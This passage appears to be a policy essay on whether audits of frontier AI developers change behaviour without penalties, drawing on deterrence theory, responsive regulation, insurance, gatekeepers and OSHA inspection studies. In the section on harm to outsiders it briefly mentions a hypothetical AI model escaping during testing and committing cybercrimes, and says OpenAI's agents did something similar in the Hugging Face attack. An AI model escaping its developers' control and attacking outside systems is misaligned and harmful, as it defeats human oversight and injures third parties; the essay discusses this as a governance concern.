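In any single round, violating is cheaper than complying, which costs 200. The expected fine is 10 in the lenient group and 150 in the strict one. But a firm that complies in the strict group may be moved back to the lenient group, where violating costs almost nothing. In the experiment, each round had a 90 percent chance of leading to another, so a firm that never complies expects to pay 1,500 in total after entering the strict group. A firm that complies there and violates only in the lenient group expects to pay about 880. Economists call this extra incentive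 to comply leverage. It disappears if the chance of release from the strict group falls from 90 percent to 10 percent, because violating all the time is then cheaper.

Cason and Gangadharan had 114 undergraduates play the game for money. With the numbers above, the students complied 63 percent of the time in the strict group and 11 percent in the lenient one. Players who calculated perfectly would always have complied in the strict group and never in the lenient one, so the students responded in the predicted direction but less sharply. Students playing for about $13 are a weak stand-in for companies. Among the field studies they cite, Helland's found that American pulp and paper firms caught in violation were inspected more often for the next one or two quarters, as the model requires. Eckert's study of Canadian petroleum storage sites found that inspections deterred later violations, but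 only slightly.

Regulators treat repeat offenders more harshly, which Shimshack and Ward (2018) call standard practice at the EPA, the workplace safety agency OSHA, the Securities and Exchange Commission and several other American agencies. They add that maintaining a given threat against frequent violators takes more of a regulator's resources, because it has to carry out the threat more often.

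Harrington's reply explains only part of the puzzle. In his model, firms with middling costs violate while their record is clean and comply once they are in the strict group, where the regulator is watching them. With the laboratory numbers, such a firm would comply about 31 percent of the time in the long run. That is more compliance than the simple model predicts, but it does not explain why so many mills had no violations at all. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, adds that Harrington's results depend heavily on firms being identical and on the regulator knowing their compliance costs. The results may not hold if costs vary and the regulator cannot see them.

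*Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation, in which the agency tolerates some violations to win more compliance elsewhere. For example, a regulator might overlook a company's late report as long as the company keeps its largest plant clean, and the company would know that this leniency could end. Both explanations still require a possible penalty. If the fine in the strict group were zero, a firm would have no reason to pay 200 a round to leave it, unless the inspections themselves were costly or disruptive.

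Some motives for compliance do not depend on fines. Cason and Gangadharan mention honesty, the wish for a green reputation, and the hope that good conduct will lead regulators to set standards that burden rivals. Weak fines may undermine honesty. Earnhart and Friesen extended Becker's model to include a manager who takes satisfaction in obeying the law, but less when threatened with penalties. In data on 508 large American chemical plants from 1995 to 2001, they found that more likely or larger penalties were associated with more pollution where enforcement was weak and less pollution where it was strong. If their explanation is right, slightly raising a token fine can increase pollution.

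### What this view predicts for audits of AI developers

Becker's model implies that AI developers will act on audit findings that are cheap to fix and leave expensive ones unfixed. Suppose that in 2028 an auditor in Illinois recommends $10 million of extra safeguards that the developer's own framework does not promise. Declining breaks no rule, so the expected penalty is zero however thorough the audit was. Even if omitting the safeguards did breach the framework, and detection and punishment were certain, the developer would face at most $1 million for a first violation, a tenth of what the safeguards cost, unless a court counted many violations.

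The first few cases would matter a great deal because there are few large developers and each can watch how officials treat the others. If the first Illinois audits report clear breaches and the Attorney General does nothing, every developer will lower its estimate of the risk of a penalty. A prompt penalty would raise that estimate for a while. California's suit against OpenAI has probably raised it already, but mainly for attacks on outsiders. Developers can learn much less from the suit about what happens after a bad audit.

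Illinois law fixes how often audits happen, so the inspection game applies instead to the Attorney General's decision whether to sue. If a higher maximum penalty made developers more careful, officials might bring fewer cases, and developers might then become less careful. More money and staff for enforcement could therefore deter violations better than a higher maximum penalty.

Based on Harrington's model, small penalties might deter more if a regulator put developers with bad audits under closer scrutiny until they passed. But Illinois requires the same annual audit of every large developer, whatever its record. Closer scrutiny would also have to bring something developers want to escape, such as larger fines or delayed releases.

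Polinsky and Shavell also give a reason to penalise a dangerous act before it does harm. The expected harm from storing chemicals in a bad tank is smaller than the harm from an actual spill, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter it, and the firm is more likely to be able to pay. The argument is stronger for catastrophic AI risks, where the damage could exceed everything the developer owns. On this view, it is better to penalise a developer for leaving an audit finding uncorrected than to sue after a disaster.

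The prediction would be wrong if developers regularly made expensive corrections after findings that no authority could punish, and no customer, insurer or investor had pressed them to. Fear of a penalty could not explain those corrections.

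## The case that inspection works by teaching and persuading

Some firms make expensive corrections even when nobody can force them to. John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, accompanied nursing-home inspectors in places where the regulator never prosecuted, and often saw profit-making homes agree to costly changes. Managers told him that they complied because it was the law, or because the inspector was right about what residents needed. Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) draws partly on such cases to argue that regulators should usually try persuasion first and punish only the firms that exploit it.

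### Violations that nobody planned

In the economists' model, a violation is a choice. Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan argued in *Going by the Book* (1982) that most firms will follow sensible rules, and that many violations come instead from ignorance, inattention or weak management. For example, a nursing home might leave medicines unlocked because the night staff never learned the rule. An inspector can correct that by pointing it out.

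Bardach and Kagan mainly objected to "regulatory unreasonableness", which arises when following a rule costs far more than the protection is worth. A rule can be sensible for an industry but unreasonable in one workplace. For example, a factory might have a slightly low guardrail on a platform that nobody uses, beside a dangerous machine that breaks no rule. An inspector who strictly enforces the rules would cite the factory for the guardrail. In their view, a good inspector would overlook it and use the goodwill to get the machine repaired.

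Later research supports part of this account. Søren Winter and Peter May's 2001 study of Danish farmers' compliance with environmental rules found that knowing the rules was critical, and that moral and social motives mattered about as much as calculation. Alm and Shimshack conclude that inspections and sanctions deter pollution, but that deterrence cannot explain all of firms' behaviour.

An inspection can also give more influence to employees who already want to comply. Braithwaite often saw safety directors at coal mines take an inspector aside and describe a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix. They said the company would pay if the inspector insisted. A nursing home administrator told Braithwaite's team that she would have no power over the owner without inspections.

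These observations come from interviews and site visits, and Braithwaite did not measure how common each motive was. He also recorded many managers whose conduct did not match their talk of responsibility. Trials of inspections without penalties better test what persuasion achieves alone. Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls during the Second World War, guessed that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would probably obey, but only if the threat to the evaders was credible. If he was right, only a fifth of firms would reliably comply through persuasion alone.

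### How punishment can backfire

A manager who takes pride in her work may take a fine as an accusation that she cares only about money. Ayres and Braithwaite expect her to resent it and to stop doing more than the rule requires. They credit Bardach and Kagan with showing how this resentment spreads through an industry, as firms teach one another to contest findings. Firms then look for loopholes, and the state writes narrower rules to close them. Inspectors end up checking small, visible breaches and missing the management failures behind them.

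Prosecution also takes time. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that a highly punitive mining inspectorate will spend more time in court than in mines.

For audits, the main drawback of inspectors acting like police is that they lose information. In Braithwaite's fieldwork, inspectors who behaved this way learned little, while friendly ones learned enough to build a case if they needed one. Staff tipped off the inspectors in nearly every nursing-home inspection he observed in Australia and the United States. But they did so partly because they feared punishment and expected the agency to go easier on people who helped it. An agency that never punishes cannot offer informants this leniency.

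Earnhart and Friesen's study of chemical plants only partly supports the resentment theory, because stronger penalties were associated with more pollution only where enforcement was weak.

### What aviation's reporting scheme protects

The standard example of giving up punishment to get information comes from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance to descend. A United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

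The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report errors and near misses. Since 1976 they have sent the reports to NASA, because people were reluctant to confess to the FAA, which could suspend their licences. NASA removes identifying details, looks for patterns and sends out warnings.

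FAA rules bar the agency from using safety reports made to NASA to punish people, unless a report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it may still record the violation, but someone who reported it to NASA within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or conduct that shows a lack of competence. It also does not cover anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

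The offer is attractive partly because the FAA could otherwise suspend the person's licence, and a regulator with no penalties would have nothing to waive. The scheme also covers individuals who gain little from their mistakes, since a pilot who misreads a chart may die. A company that knowingly omits a safeguard, by contrast, saves money, and the scheme would not protect a pilot who broke a rule deliberately either.

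### The enforcement pyramid

*Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes Ayres and Braithwaite's model as arguably the most influential recent model of regulatory enforcement. The model starts from tit-for-tat, a strategy that the political scientist John Scholz applied to regulation in 1984. The regulator cooperates until the firm cheats, then punishes it promptly, and goes back to cooperating once the firm complies. Scholz reached this strategy by assuming that firms care only about costs, and Braithwaite reached it by assuming that many managers also want to do right.

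The pyramid replaces the single switch between leniency and punishment with a series of steps. Suppose an inspector finds that a nursing home ties residents to their chairs because it has too few staff. Under the example that Ayres and Braithwaite give, the regulator would proceed as follows:

1. The inspector explains the problem and tries to persuade the manager to fix it.
2. If the home does not change, the regulator sends a warning letter.
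3. If the letter fails, the regulator imposes a civil penalty.
4. If the home still refuses, the regulator brings a criminal prosecution.
5. After that, it suspends the home's licence or shuts it temporarily.
6. As a last resort, it revokes the licence for good.

The diagram is a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom. The sanctions shown are only examples, and their order can differ between industries.

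The pyramid's middle steps matter because a regulator with only one drastic sanction can rarely use it. For example, taking a television station off the air is politically impossible for all but the worst offences, so the threat is not very credible. The steps also discourage stalling. Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin showed that a firm may gain by delaying compliance while it negotiates with the regulator, but under the pyramid, delay brings harsher penalties and more frequent inspections.

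Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* claims that removing the severest sanctions, at the top of the enforcement pyramid, would leave less room for persuasion, because a firm that knows the regulator could shut it down has a reason to settle matters in conversation. The theory grew partly out of a classification of 96 Australian agencies. One group, including the central bank and the broadcasting regulator, had enormous powers and almost never used them. The data could not show whether this group got better compliance than the others, and Braithwaite presented the theory as tentative.

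Both camps therefore want severe sanctions to exist, but they disagree about when and how often to use them. Followers of Becker think each unpunished violation lowers the expected penalty. Ayres and Braithwaite think a first violation can go unpunished without harm if the firm expects to be punished for a second. Firms may stop heeding warnings if the regulator never goes further, since the paper mills that Shimshack and Ward studied seem to have learned from unpunished violations. Bluffing can work for a while. Keith Hawkins found that British water-pollution inspectors presented prosecution as a terrible prospect, although the resulting fines were tiny. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that such an image would last long in a country as litigious as the United States.

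They also concede that starting with persuasion fails in some cases. A firm that cares only about profit will cheat if it expects to meet the regulator only once. An owner who would rather lose the business than obey will ignore fines as well as persuasion, so the regulator needs the power to stop the activity.

### Persuasion and the evaluation of frontier AI

Persuasion seems to suit frontier AI because the technology changes quickly. Braithwaite argued that regulators must rely more on persuasion where technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and co-authors start from the same difficulty in their "trust but verify" case for SB 53, California's frontier AI law. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave society exposed to serious risks. They would therefore trust companies, which hold much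 of the technical expertise, to design the safeguards.

Recent changes in AI testing show how a detailed rule might have become outdated. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. A law requiring this test would have seemed sensible, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which evaluates AI models, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to alarming behaviour.

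Evaluators who want to see those procedures need the company's help. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research group GovAI, recommends giving them employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. A law can compel a company to hand over documents, but it is harder to compel an engineer to mention a worry nobody asked about. California says its subpoena to OpenAI produced little, which is consistent with this.

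For now, developers choose whether to give outside evaluators access. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who now promotes outside audits, told Fortune that nobody forces companies to work with outside experts (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). If early findings led straight to lawsuits, developers might admit fewer evaluators or tell them less. This is a serious argument against punishing every bad finding, but a weaker one against punishing developers that leave serious findings uncorrected, because they could avoid the penalty by fixing the fault.

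Employees may also keep quiet because they fear their employer. OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026, and two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, removing penalties on the company would not make its staff more candid, and they would need protection of their own.

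Teaching may achieve less in frontier AI than in nursing homes. An inspector who has seen hundreds of homes can tell a manager things she does not know, but an AI evaluator often knows less about a model than its developers do. Evaluators can still notice what a busy company has missed, or bring expertise in areas such as deception by AI models. They are less likely to help when the developer understands the risk and has decided that the safeguard costs too much.

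SB 53 resembles what Ayres and Braithwaite call enforced self-regulation, an intermediate step between pure self-regulation and detailed state rules. In their scheme, firms write their own rules, and the state approves them and enforces them if the firms do not. SB 53 omits the approval, so nobody has to agree beforehand that a developer's framework is good enough.

American laws on frontier AI also lack most of the sanctions more severe than a civil penalty. For example, regulators have no operating licence to suspend, whereas the European Commission can ask a provider to withdraw a model. Trying persuasion first is riskier where one violation could cause a catastrophe, because the regulator might not get a second chance.

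### Bogen's reply

Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta, said in September 2026 that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that she cited the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. Aviation is therefore an example for both sides, because its reporting scheme collects information well but someone else still has to act on it.

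CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), which Bogen wrote with two colleagues, gives an example from hiring. In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Bogen and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. A company could point to an audit that never examined the most important risk. In an earlier talk, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (2025), Bogen called this result "checkbox compliance" and argued that each method of assessment involves a trade-off between access and credibility, because an evaluator whom the company trusts will see more, but outsiders have more reason to doubt the verdict.

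That doubt grows when companies pay their own evaluators. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, points out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would bar payments that depend on the findings and leave evaluators full editorial control. Ayres and Braithwaite worried about the same problem among government inspectors, because the friendly contact that helps inspectors get information can also make them too sympathetic to the firm. They proposed giving public-interest groups a formal part in enforcement, so that a regulator and a firm could not settle everything between themselves.

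Some of the strongest supporters of embedded evaluators accept much of Bogen's point. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. GovAI asks for clear ways to escalate a concern. Inside the company, an evaluator can easily take an ignored warning to the chief executive or the board. If they also refuse to act, and the fault breaks neither the framework nor any other law, an American evaluator has no regulator that can order a correction. The evaluator could still publish the finding, if the contract allows it, and hope that customers or investors respond.

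## The case that buyers, insurers and investors can punish instead of the state

An auditor's finding can cost a company money even if no court or regulator acts on it. Customers may leave, an insurer may charge more, and investors may withhold funds. Some scholars think these consequences could provide much of the deterrence that government penalties would.

Customers and investors can respond to a fault that breaks no law. For example, if a bank reads in a published audit summary that an AI developer lacks a safeguard, it can buy from another developer, even if the first never promised that safeguard. The bank does not have to prove its case, and no statute limits how much business the developer can lose. The bank can also act at its next contract renewal, whereas a fine may come years after the violation.

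### Lost sales when customers learn of a fault

In this invented example, an audit finds a fault that would cost a developer $10 million to fix. The highest possible fine is $1 million, and business customers bring in $1 billion of profit a year. The finding drives away a customer only if the customer:

- hears about it;
- believes it;
- thinks the fault could harm its own business;
- can buy something comparable elsewhere.

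Suppose the finding has a 50 percent chance of becoming public. If it does, 40 percent of customers believe it, 25 percent of those think the fault affects them, and 40 percent of that group can switch. The developer then expects to lose 2 percent of its business, or $20 million of profit in a year, so fixing the fault is cheaper. If each of the four figures were half as large, the expected loss would fall to $1.25 million, and leaving the fault alone would be cheaper.

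Developers have some control over whether customers learn the truth. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. They propose four levels of assurance that tell readers how far they can rely on an audit. At the lower levels, the auditor depends heavily on what the company says. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

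Customers' interests also limit what they will punish. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that AI companies already have a strong commercial reason to stop their models from inventing facts, because invented facts put off buyers. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no comparable advantage in sales. If every leading model has the same fault, customers who want a leading model cannot avoid it by switching.

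### Insurers who raise premiums or refuse cover

Liability insurers pay the damages that a company owes to people it has harmed, so they have a financial reason to read its audit reports carefully.

Suppose an insurer thinks a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of facing a $500 million claim. It would charge $5 million a year, before adding its costs and profit. After a bad audit, the insurer raises its estimate to 3 percent and the premium to $15 million. A $10 million repair that brought the premium back to $5 million would pay for itself in a year.

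Trout writes that insurers can also make the company pay part of each claim, require particular safety practices, inspect the company, or refuse to pay if it has broken the policy's terms. Refusing cover altogether may hurt a developer most, because general liability and cyber policies are, in his words, "practically a prerequisite" for selling to large businesses. A developer without cover would then lose sales even if its customers never saw the audit.

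*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for certifying high-risk AI systems, takes this argument furthest. Insurers would refuse to cover any system without a certificate, making it "uninsurable, and therefore commercially unusable". Tomei, Jain and Franklin make a more modest case in *AI Governance through Markets* (2025). They see cyber insurance as a precedent because it has encouraged companies and insurers to analyse and price cyber risk more accurately, though they say cyber insurance is still in its infancy.

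Insurance can also make firms less careful because the insurer will pay for the damage, an effect economists call moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and prices outweigh this effect. Trout acknowledges that scholars have documented failures as well as successes. Some insurers have charged too little to win market share, and some have encouraged clients to comply superficially or hide information to avoid liability.

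Many insurers do not yet charge for AI risk. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes a system for insuring AI agents, most of insurers' exposure to this risk comes from older policies that do not mention AI. Nearly half of surveyed underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses reported mature controls on autonomous agents. An insurer that does not know it covers a risk will not raise the premium after a bad audit. The report suggests that insurers could test AI systems before covering them, much as cyber insurers simulate attacks on a client's network.

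### Gatekeepers who require a clean report

A gatekeeper is a person or organization whose approval a company needs before it can go ahead. For example, a bank might lend only after a satisfactory audit, or the underwriters of a share sale might refuse to proceed until the company fixes a fault. A certifier can withhold a certificate that customers require.

Gatekeepers can learn about faults that the public never hears of, because they can demand the full report as a condition of the deal. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential acquirers and product-testing laboratories under controlled terms. Governments can also act as gatekeepers, as customers rather than regulators. Brundage and colleagues recommend that public agencies require audits when they buy frontier AI and require developers to hold insurance that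 explicitly covers AI risks.

Punishment by buyers, insurers or investors works only if the company cannot easily switch to less demanding ones. A lender that insists on a repair may lose the deal to one that does not. This is a risk in frontier AI, where investors have been eager. Trout wrote that many were willing to fund OpenAI in 2025 despite its heavy losses.

### Peers who share a reputation

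If customers cannot tell careful firms from careless ones, an accident at one firm damages them all. Each firm then has a reason to press the others to be careful. But each firm also benefits from the others' efforts, so it may be tempted to do less itself.

The best-known example is the American nuclear industry after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Plant owners realised that another accident anywhere could ruin them all, so they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect plants and grade their performance. Trout explains that INPO relies mostly on peer pressure. But a plant must also belong to INPO to buy a policy from the industry's own insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which uses INPO's inspections when it sets premiums.

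Peers may prefer hiding a fault to fixing it. When Three Mile Island's owner sued the manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed the two to settle, and the case ended abruptly. Trout also stresses that federal regulators could still revoke a plant's licence if peer pressure failed.

AI developers may find it harder to police each other. They compete for the same customers, so one firm's bad audit may bring the others business, unless the fault frightens customers away from AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) adds that companies may break antitrust law by sharing safety information directly, so they need an intermediary.

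The table shows what each mechanism needs before an audit finding can cost a developer money.

| Who responds | How they learn of the finding | Why they might believe it | Why it matters to them | What they need in order to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Published report or press coverage | Trusted auditor | Fault could harm their business | Comparable product elsewhere |
| Insurers | Report from the applicant, or their own tests | Their own expertise | They would pay the claims | Freedom to charge more or refuse cover |
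| Gatekeepers | Full report as a condition of the deal | Auditor they have approved | Their money or reputation is at risk | Other business, and no lax rival |
| Peers | Shared inspections | Inspectors who know the industry | Scandal would damage them all | Some way to exclude or embarrass the firm |

### Private regulators under government licence

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) extend the gatekeeper idea into a system of regulation, proposing that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which would probably have to buy such oversight itself. They first set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and think it answers two problems: governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and industry standards bodies have no democratic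 authority to decide how much risk the public should bear.

They give the example of models that might help someone make a biological weapon:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as high confidence that terrorists cannot use a model to produce certain toxins.
2. An expert group licenses testing companies that can show that their methods achieve this.
3. Every frontier developer must hire one of the licensed companies by a fixed date.
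4. The government checks the testers' results, and can suspend or revoke the licence of any that fall short.

The private regulators could impose requirements and collect fines with the government's authorisation. Developers could switch between regulators, so the regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but their licences would prevent them from competing by accepting worse outcomes.

A private regulator that depends on developers for its income has a reason to be lenient, and Hadfield and Clark discuss two cases where weak government oversight allowed such failures. Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors relied on credit-rating agencies that were protected from liability for their errors and had no formal government oversight. Before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration had too little money to oversee the company properly. Hadfield and Clark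 conclude that their model cannot make up for a government's lack of will to regulate. Private regulators would bring new tools and more expertise, but the government's threat to revoke their licences would still have to be credible.

Ball's plan would reward developers for meeting a heightened standard of care. Developers could choose to join a private, government-authorised body that would certify that they meet the standard, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their models. A developer that ignored a serious finding could presumably lose its certificate and the protection with it, which might cost it far more than a state fine. Several bodies would compete, and Ball includes safeguards to stop them from lowering their standards to attract developers. Developers would join only if the protection were valuable enough, so the plan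 still depends on a real risk of losing in court.

### When the victims are outsiders

Customers, insurers and investors mainly care about harm to themselves, but the gravest AI risks fall on other people. A company that uses a model to write software will notice if the code fails but may never learn that the same model helped a stranger design a pathogen. As an example of harm to outsiders, Trout described a model that escapes during testing and commits serious cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. OpenAI's agents did something similar in the Hugging Face attack.

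Insurers care only about harm that their clients must pay for and that the policy covers. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payout for any single claim. A finding that a model could help shut down a power grid might therefore leave the premium unchanged.

Supporters of private enforcement reply that the law can make these harms matter to insurers and investors. If developers are liable to outside victims, their insurers face larger claims and their investors face larger losses. Liability deters a company less if it could not pay the damages. Suppose a developer has $5 billion in assets and a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year, but the company expects to lose only $5 million because it cannot lose more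 than its assets. It has little reason to insure against damages it would never pay, so the government would have to make insurance compulsory. A $20 billion policy would cost about $20 million a year before the insurer's expenses, and the company could reduce that cost by making its models safer.

Trout estimates that private insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. He expected inability to pay to be the main problem in frontier AI, but concluded that the largest technology companies could survive a bill of that size. He thought some start-ups could not, though several have since grown a great deal. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash.

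Trout's case for compulsory insurance rests more on the race between developers. An insurer has no stake in which developer wins, so it can require the same minimum safeguards from all of them and pay for research that no single developer wants to fund. Trout would prefer one specialised insurer for catastrophic risks, ideally a mutual owned by the developers, and would bar developers from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the growth of AI insurance, although he says it did not fund the research.

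Larger disasters would need other arrangements. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposed that the government charge developers premiums based on the risk of harm that private insurers cannot cover, and spend the money on safety research. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. But nobody could pay compensation for human extinction, and the premium for a disaster that has never happened would be partly a guess.

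Compulsory insurance also needs a credible penalty for going uninsured. A regulator can check whether a developer is insured much more easily than it can judge whether a safeguard is adequate. But if developers expect no penalty, those that most need cover are the least likely to buy it.

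## Do inspections change behaviour when no penalty follows?

Researchers have rarely been able to observe what firms do when an inspector finds a violation but no penalty can follow, because nearly every inspectorate they have studied can issue fines. Instead, they have compared the effect of an additional inspection with that of an additional fine, inspections that led to a penalty with those that did not, and firms randomly chosen for extra inspections with firms that were not chosen.

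### Orders, inspections and fines at paper mills

Regulators inspected the paper mills in Shimshack and Ward's study 2,132 times over nine years. They issued 24 fines, averaging $48,000, and took 44 formal actions without a fine, mostly administrative orders, consent orders and formal notices of noncompliance. Shimshack and Ward estimated how each kind of action changed the chance that a mill would exceed its limits over the next two years.

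After a fine, the violation rate across the state fell by about two thirds for a year. Formal actions without a fine had no detectable effect, either on the mill that received one or on its neighbours. Forty-four is a small sample, but the margins of error are narrow enough to make an effect close to that of a fine unlikely. This is evidence against the view that firms mainly need someone to point out the fault, because a formal order does that with the authority of the state.

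Regulators send orders to mills that are doing badly, which could hide any benefit of the orders. Shimshack and Ward accounted for some mills being generally worse than others, but not for temporary bad spells that prompted orders. They thought this mattered little because sanctions arrive long after the violation, with fines taking more than five months on average.

Inspections reduced violations more than orders did. On the scale of the statistical model, one more inspection in the past year lowered a mill's tendency to violate by a little over a third as much as a recent fine in its state did. The fine also affected every mill in the state, while the inspection affected only the mill inspected. By the second year, an inspection's effect was only a sixth as large and could have been zero. Shimshack and Ward thought this quick fading made sense if inspectors mostly spot maintenance problems,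 which fits the teaching view. But inspectors also gather evidence for later fines, so the threat of a penalty may explain some of the effect.

The estimated effect of inspections is fragile. In the raw comparison, mills with more inspections had more violations, because regulators visited the mills they suspected. Shimshack and Ward corrected for this by using how often the regulator inspected other mills in the same month, which reflects how busy its inspectors were rather than how the mill behaved. Inspections appeared to help only after that correction. When Shimshack and Ward combined the figures for each mill's separate pipes and pollutants, the effect fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

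The law already required at least one inspection of each of these mills every year, and the mills reported their discharges monthly. The study therefore measures the effect of an extra inspection on a firm that is already monitored. It does not show the effect of a first inspection on an unmonitored firm, which might be much larger. AI developers are monitored less than the mills were, so the study may be a poor guide to the effect of a first audit.

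### Safety inspections with and without a penalty

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects American workplaces and can fine employers for hazards. It records both inspections and fines, which has let researchers compare inspections that ended in a penalty with those that did not.

*Does Regulatory Enforcement Work?* (Gray and Scholz, 1993) followed 6,842 large manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985 and found that injuries fell by about 22 percent over the few years after an inspection that imposed a penalty. *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries* (Gray and Mendeloff, 2005) extended the period and found that the effect of inspections with penalties shrank from about 19 percent in 1979–85 to 11 percent in 1987–91 and a statistically insignificant 1 percent in 1992–98. Gray and Mendeloff could not fully explain the decline.

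In *A New Estimate of the Impact of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injury Rates*, Amelia Haviland and colleagues (2012) studied Pennsylvania manufacturers between 1998 and 2005. Inspections with penalties cut injuries by 19 to 24 percent a year for two years, while inspections without penalties had no detectable effect. Inspections of workplaces with fewer than 20 or more than 250 employees also had no detectable effect, so the result may not apply to very large firms. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Regulatory Enforcement*, by Emile Tompa and colleagues (2016), found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties do not.

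This does not settle the question in favour of the penalty view, because inspectors do not hand out penalties at random, and the workplaces without penalties had, on the whole, less to correct. For example, an inspector might find an unguarded press in one factory. OSHA fines the owner, who fits a guard, and injuries fall. A second factory already has guards on its presses, so it receives no fine and its injuries stay the same. Comparing the two would attribute the improvement to the fine, when the inspector's discovery alone might have produced it.

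A proper test of the teaching view requires workplaces where an inspector found a serious hazard but no fine followed. The comparisons above mostly mix those workplaces with ones where the inspector found nothing.

*OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that comparing inspected with uninspected workplaces can also mislead, even after the usual statistical adjustments. Researchers therefore looked for inspections that an agency had assigned at random.

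### Safety inspections chosen by lot

California's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some of the workplaces it inspected. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent relative to the comparison group, with a margin of error from about 2 to 18 percent, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The U.S. Department of Labor's review of the study, published under the same title, notes that employment at the inspected firms did not appear to suffer.

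The same researchers then studied a much larger federal programme that targeted workplaces with very high injury rates. OSHA often had too few inspectors to visit every workplace on its list, so its software drew a random subset. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, covers 13,251 establishments in the lottery between 2001 and 2010, both selected and unselected. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work fell by 3 percent at the selected workplaces, a result just short of statistical significance.

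Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) reach a larger estimate in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, where each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9 percent. Much of the gap between the two figures probably arises because the lottery did not fully determine which workplaces were inspected. By the fourth year, inspectors had visited 78 percent of the selected workplaces and 28 percent of the others, so comparing the two groups understates the effect of being inspected.

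The injury figures came from employers. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge in their online appendix that an inspection could raise reported injuries if it led a firm to keep better records, or lower them if it made the firm want to avoid another visit. They focused on injuries that cause absence from work because firms are less likely to leave these out.

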